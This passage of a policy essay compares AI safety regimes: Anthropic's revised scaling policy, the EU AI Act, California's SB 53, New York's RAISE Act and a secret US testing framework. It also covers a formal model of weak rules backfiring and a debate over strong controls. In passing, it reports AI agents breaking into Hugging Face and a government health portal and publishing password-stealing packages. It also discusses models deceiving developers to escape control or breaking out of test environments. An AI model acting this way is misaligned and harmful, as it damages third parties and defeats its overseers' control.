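Critics think the new policy broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old commitments, some of them when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

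The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was close to it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads the new version as allowing Anthropic to be the first to reach a threshold without those safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, defends it by arguing that nobody knew enough to choose binding commitments wisely. His colleague Sam Bowman concedes that the company misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by 2026, but thinks the new promises are meaningful because outsiders can verify more of them. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company to answer for having made the promise.

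That seems the fairest position. Anthropic announced the change openly instead of quietly missing its own deadline, and it has since chosen to delay a training run by six weeks. Mowshowitz promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, though six weeks may not satisfy him. But a developer can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes burdensome, so the policy is a weak regulator when people most need one, which is when a company is under pressure and wants to continue.

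### Laws in Europe, California and New York

A law can bind every developer in a market, which removes much of the competition problem. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a complete control loop. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

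Incident reporting, the sensor in this system, is the weak part. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data may not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind courts or companies.

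OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or keys. It has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal.

There is a second gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July break-in. LawAI thinks the incident probably fell under the Act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident.

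California's law, SB 53, has narrower reporting rules. A developer has to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also has to report harm that reaches 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives the developer to escape control, the developer has to report it only if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could break out of its test environment and attack another company without the developer having to report it.

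The state also receives summaries of developers' assessments of the risk from internal use. Developers choose which assessments to carry out, and a company that investigates less has less to report, so using these summaries as a sensor gives companies an incentive to investigate less. SB 53 makes a company's published safety framework binding, but the company can change the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

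California's governor has asked for proposals to improve SB 53. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a list of observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses and look for incidents, and the state could demand records and examine systems. LawAI also wants the state to warn other developers exposed to the same fault, which the law does not authorise. Aviation already works much like this, and pilots report near misses partly because the rules protect them when they do.

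New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state makes a developer get approval before releasing a model.

Both state laws may be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that seeks federal legislation to override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. A single national rule would be easier for companies to follow, but if Congress removed the state laws before replacing them, the United States would lose its only frontier AI laws that require reports.

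Courts could also act as regulators. Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey legislator, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argue, in an article that LawAI reproduces, that developers should be liable for crimes their systems commit. They point out that overseers chosen by developers have a conflict of interest and cannot impose serious consequences. Liability doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that occurs. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the technology best. It would probably work well for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It works worse for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and bankrupting it would do little for the victims of a pandemic.

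No national law binds foreign rivals. Another article on the LawAI page proposes that the United States stop restricting China's access to chips if China agrees to limit the use of AI to speed up AI research. China has little reason to accept such a limit while the restrictions continue, because better methods are its best hope of making up for having fewer chips. The logic is sound, but American leaders would have to make a large concession by accepting that China might catch up. Both sides would also still need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

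### The unpublished American framework

The US government has so far relied on executive action. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The government also helps to choose the partners who get early access. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

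On paper, the order creates a sensor for one capability and gives nobody the power to intervene. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The shutdown lasted 19 days, and businesses that had built products on the models lost access without warning.

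OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and waited until the administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that when the government has just punished one company and others have taken note, a programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right.

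Nobody outside the government and the participating companies knows what the tests require. The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to release results or disclose whether a company took part. The administration also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Small companies cannot prepare for the tests without seeing the rules, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that large developers have seen them while most open-source developers have not.

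Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods classified. She considers security review before release reasonable in principle, but she wants a published trigger, a written explanation for each decision, a right of appeal and a time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

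Her time limit places the burden of proof on the government, whereas OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule placed it on the developer. Placing it on the government seems right for most models, since an agency that could delay indefinitely would never have to make its case. But the government should be able to get an extension more easily when the developer plans to publish a model's weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

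The choice of Anthropic as the target raised further doubts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from some defence work.

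The Commerce Department may still have had good reasons in June, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might have done the same. But when a government is in a dispute with a company and keeps its criteria secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for safety or to punish the company.

The next table shows which parts of the control loop each measure supplies:

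| Measure | Senses | Decides | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers' tests and incident reports | Developers at first; the Commission can overrule them | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of a few severe incidents; summaries of internal risk assessments | Developers, under their own frameworks | Penalties for breaking the rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | Developers, under their own frameworks | Penalties for breaking the rules |
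| US executive order of June 2026 | Classified cyber tests on models that developers submit | The NSA's director, but only on which models qualify | Nothing |
| US export controls of June 2026 | No published process | The Commerce Department | Forced withdrawal of two models |

### When weak rules reduce safety

Most AI products involve at least two companies. One builds a general model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising patients' records. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a formal model that regulating the second company can make the product less safe than having no rule, even though that company is the one that knows the patients and the hospital.

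In the model, the general developer first invests in safety and performance, and the specialist then adds to both. Each further improvement costs a company more than the last. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. A rule sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

The mechanism is easiest to see in their simplest example, looking only at safety. Each company receives half the revenue, so it earns 0.5 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and it pays the square of its own contribution. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25, which makes 0.5 in total. The general developer's profit from safety is

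0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now suppose that the law requires the specialist to bring the finished product up to 0.45. That looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that. But the general developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. Its profit rises to

0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The specialist is worse off but continues, because it still earns money from the product's performance. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, while a minimum of 0.6 would raise safety.

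Stronger rules for both companies do much better. If the general developer must contribute 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from it rises to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25. The companies need an enforceable rule to reach this result, because under a simple promise each would gain by doing less than it had agreed.

Laufer and colleagues consider games of this type in which costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation. They prove that in every such game, some weak rule on specialists backfires. A rule that targets only the general developer never backfires in their model. The proof assumes one company of each kind, penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and adaptation that never makes a model less safe, though in practice adapting a model can weaken its safeguards.

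The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for a hospital buying software but not for a criminal who wants help with an attack. Where the market gives developers no reason to invest in safety, there is no voluntary investment for a weak rule to reduce. The result is therefore most useful as a warning about ordinary products, and as another argument for placing duties on the companies that build general AI models, as the EU, California and New York do.

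### The cost of strong controls

A government with the power to stop any dangerous model could also misuse that power. It might give its own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company whose owner had criticised the president. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against what they call extraordinary interventions. These restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

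They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of those weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These efforts have worked as well as they have because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and open models catch up with the best ones within months. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict open weights, and might eventually have to control what researchers publish and where they travel. New technologies would bring demands for more controls, so the government's powers would keep growing.

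History gives this argument some support. In its 1990s campaign against strong encryption, the US government criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. It later gave up most of its restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the invention of dynamite, by contrast, fear of bombings contributed to a lasting expansion of state surveillance.

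Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience instead, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unexpected input to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download one, but they mostly helped defenders, who used them to repair their own software before attackers could exploit the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires, and that this makes a ban look more attractive than it is.

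One objection to waiting for evidence of harm is that some harms cannot be repaired. Software companies learned from attacks because they could repair the damage and try again. But if a government may restrict a model that can design pathogens only after someone has used it to cause harm, the restriction comes too late to protect the victims.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. These measures also restrict people before any harm occurs and involve some surveillance, but only of people who buy particular materials, not of everyone who uses a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should also be able to stop a model.

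The case for letting a government delay a model's release is strong when the model could help someone make biological weapons. Wrongly delaying a hosted model harms some customers and patients, but the government can allow its release a month later, whereas nobody can recall a contagious disease. The case is much weaker for persuasion or ordinary cybercrime, because the harm is usually easier to repair and control over what models may say is especially easy to abuse.

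Governments do not readily give up powers, so a power to stop models needs limits from the start. The Center for American Progress proposes temporary restrictions with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. An expiry date would also help because, as Toner warned, the same rule becomes more intrusive as AI gets cheaper and more people can train a dangerous model. At some point, the government would probably do more good by spending the enforcement money on vaccines and software repairs.
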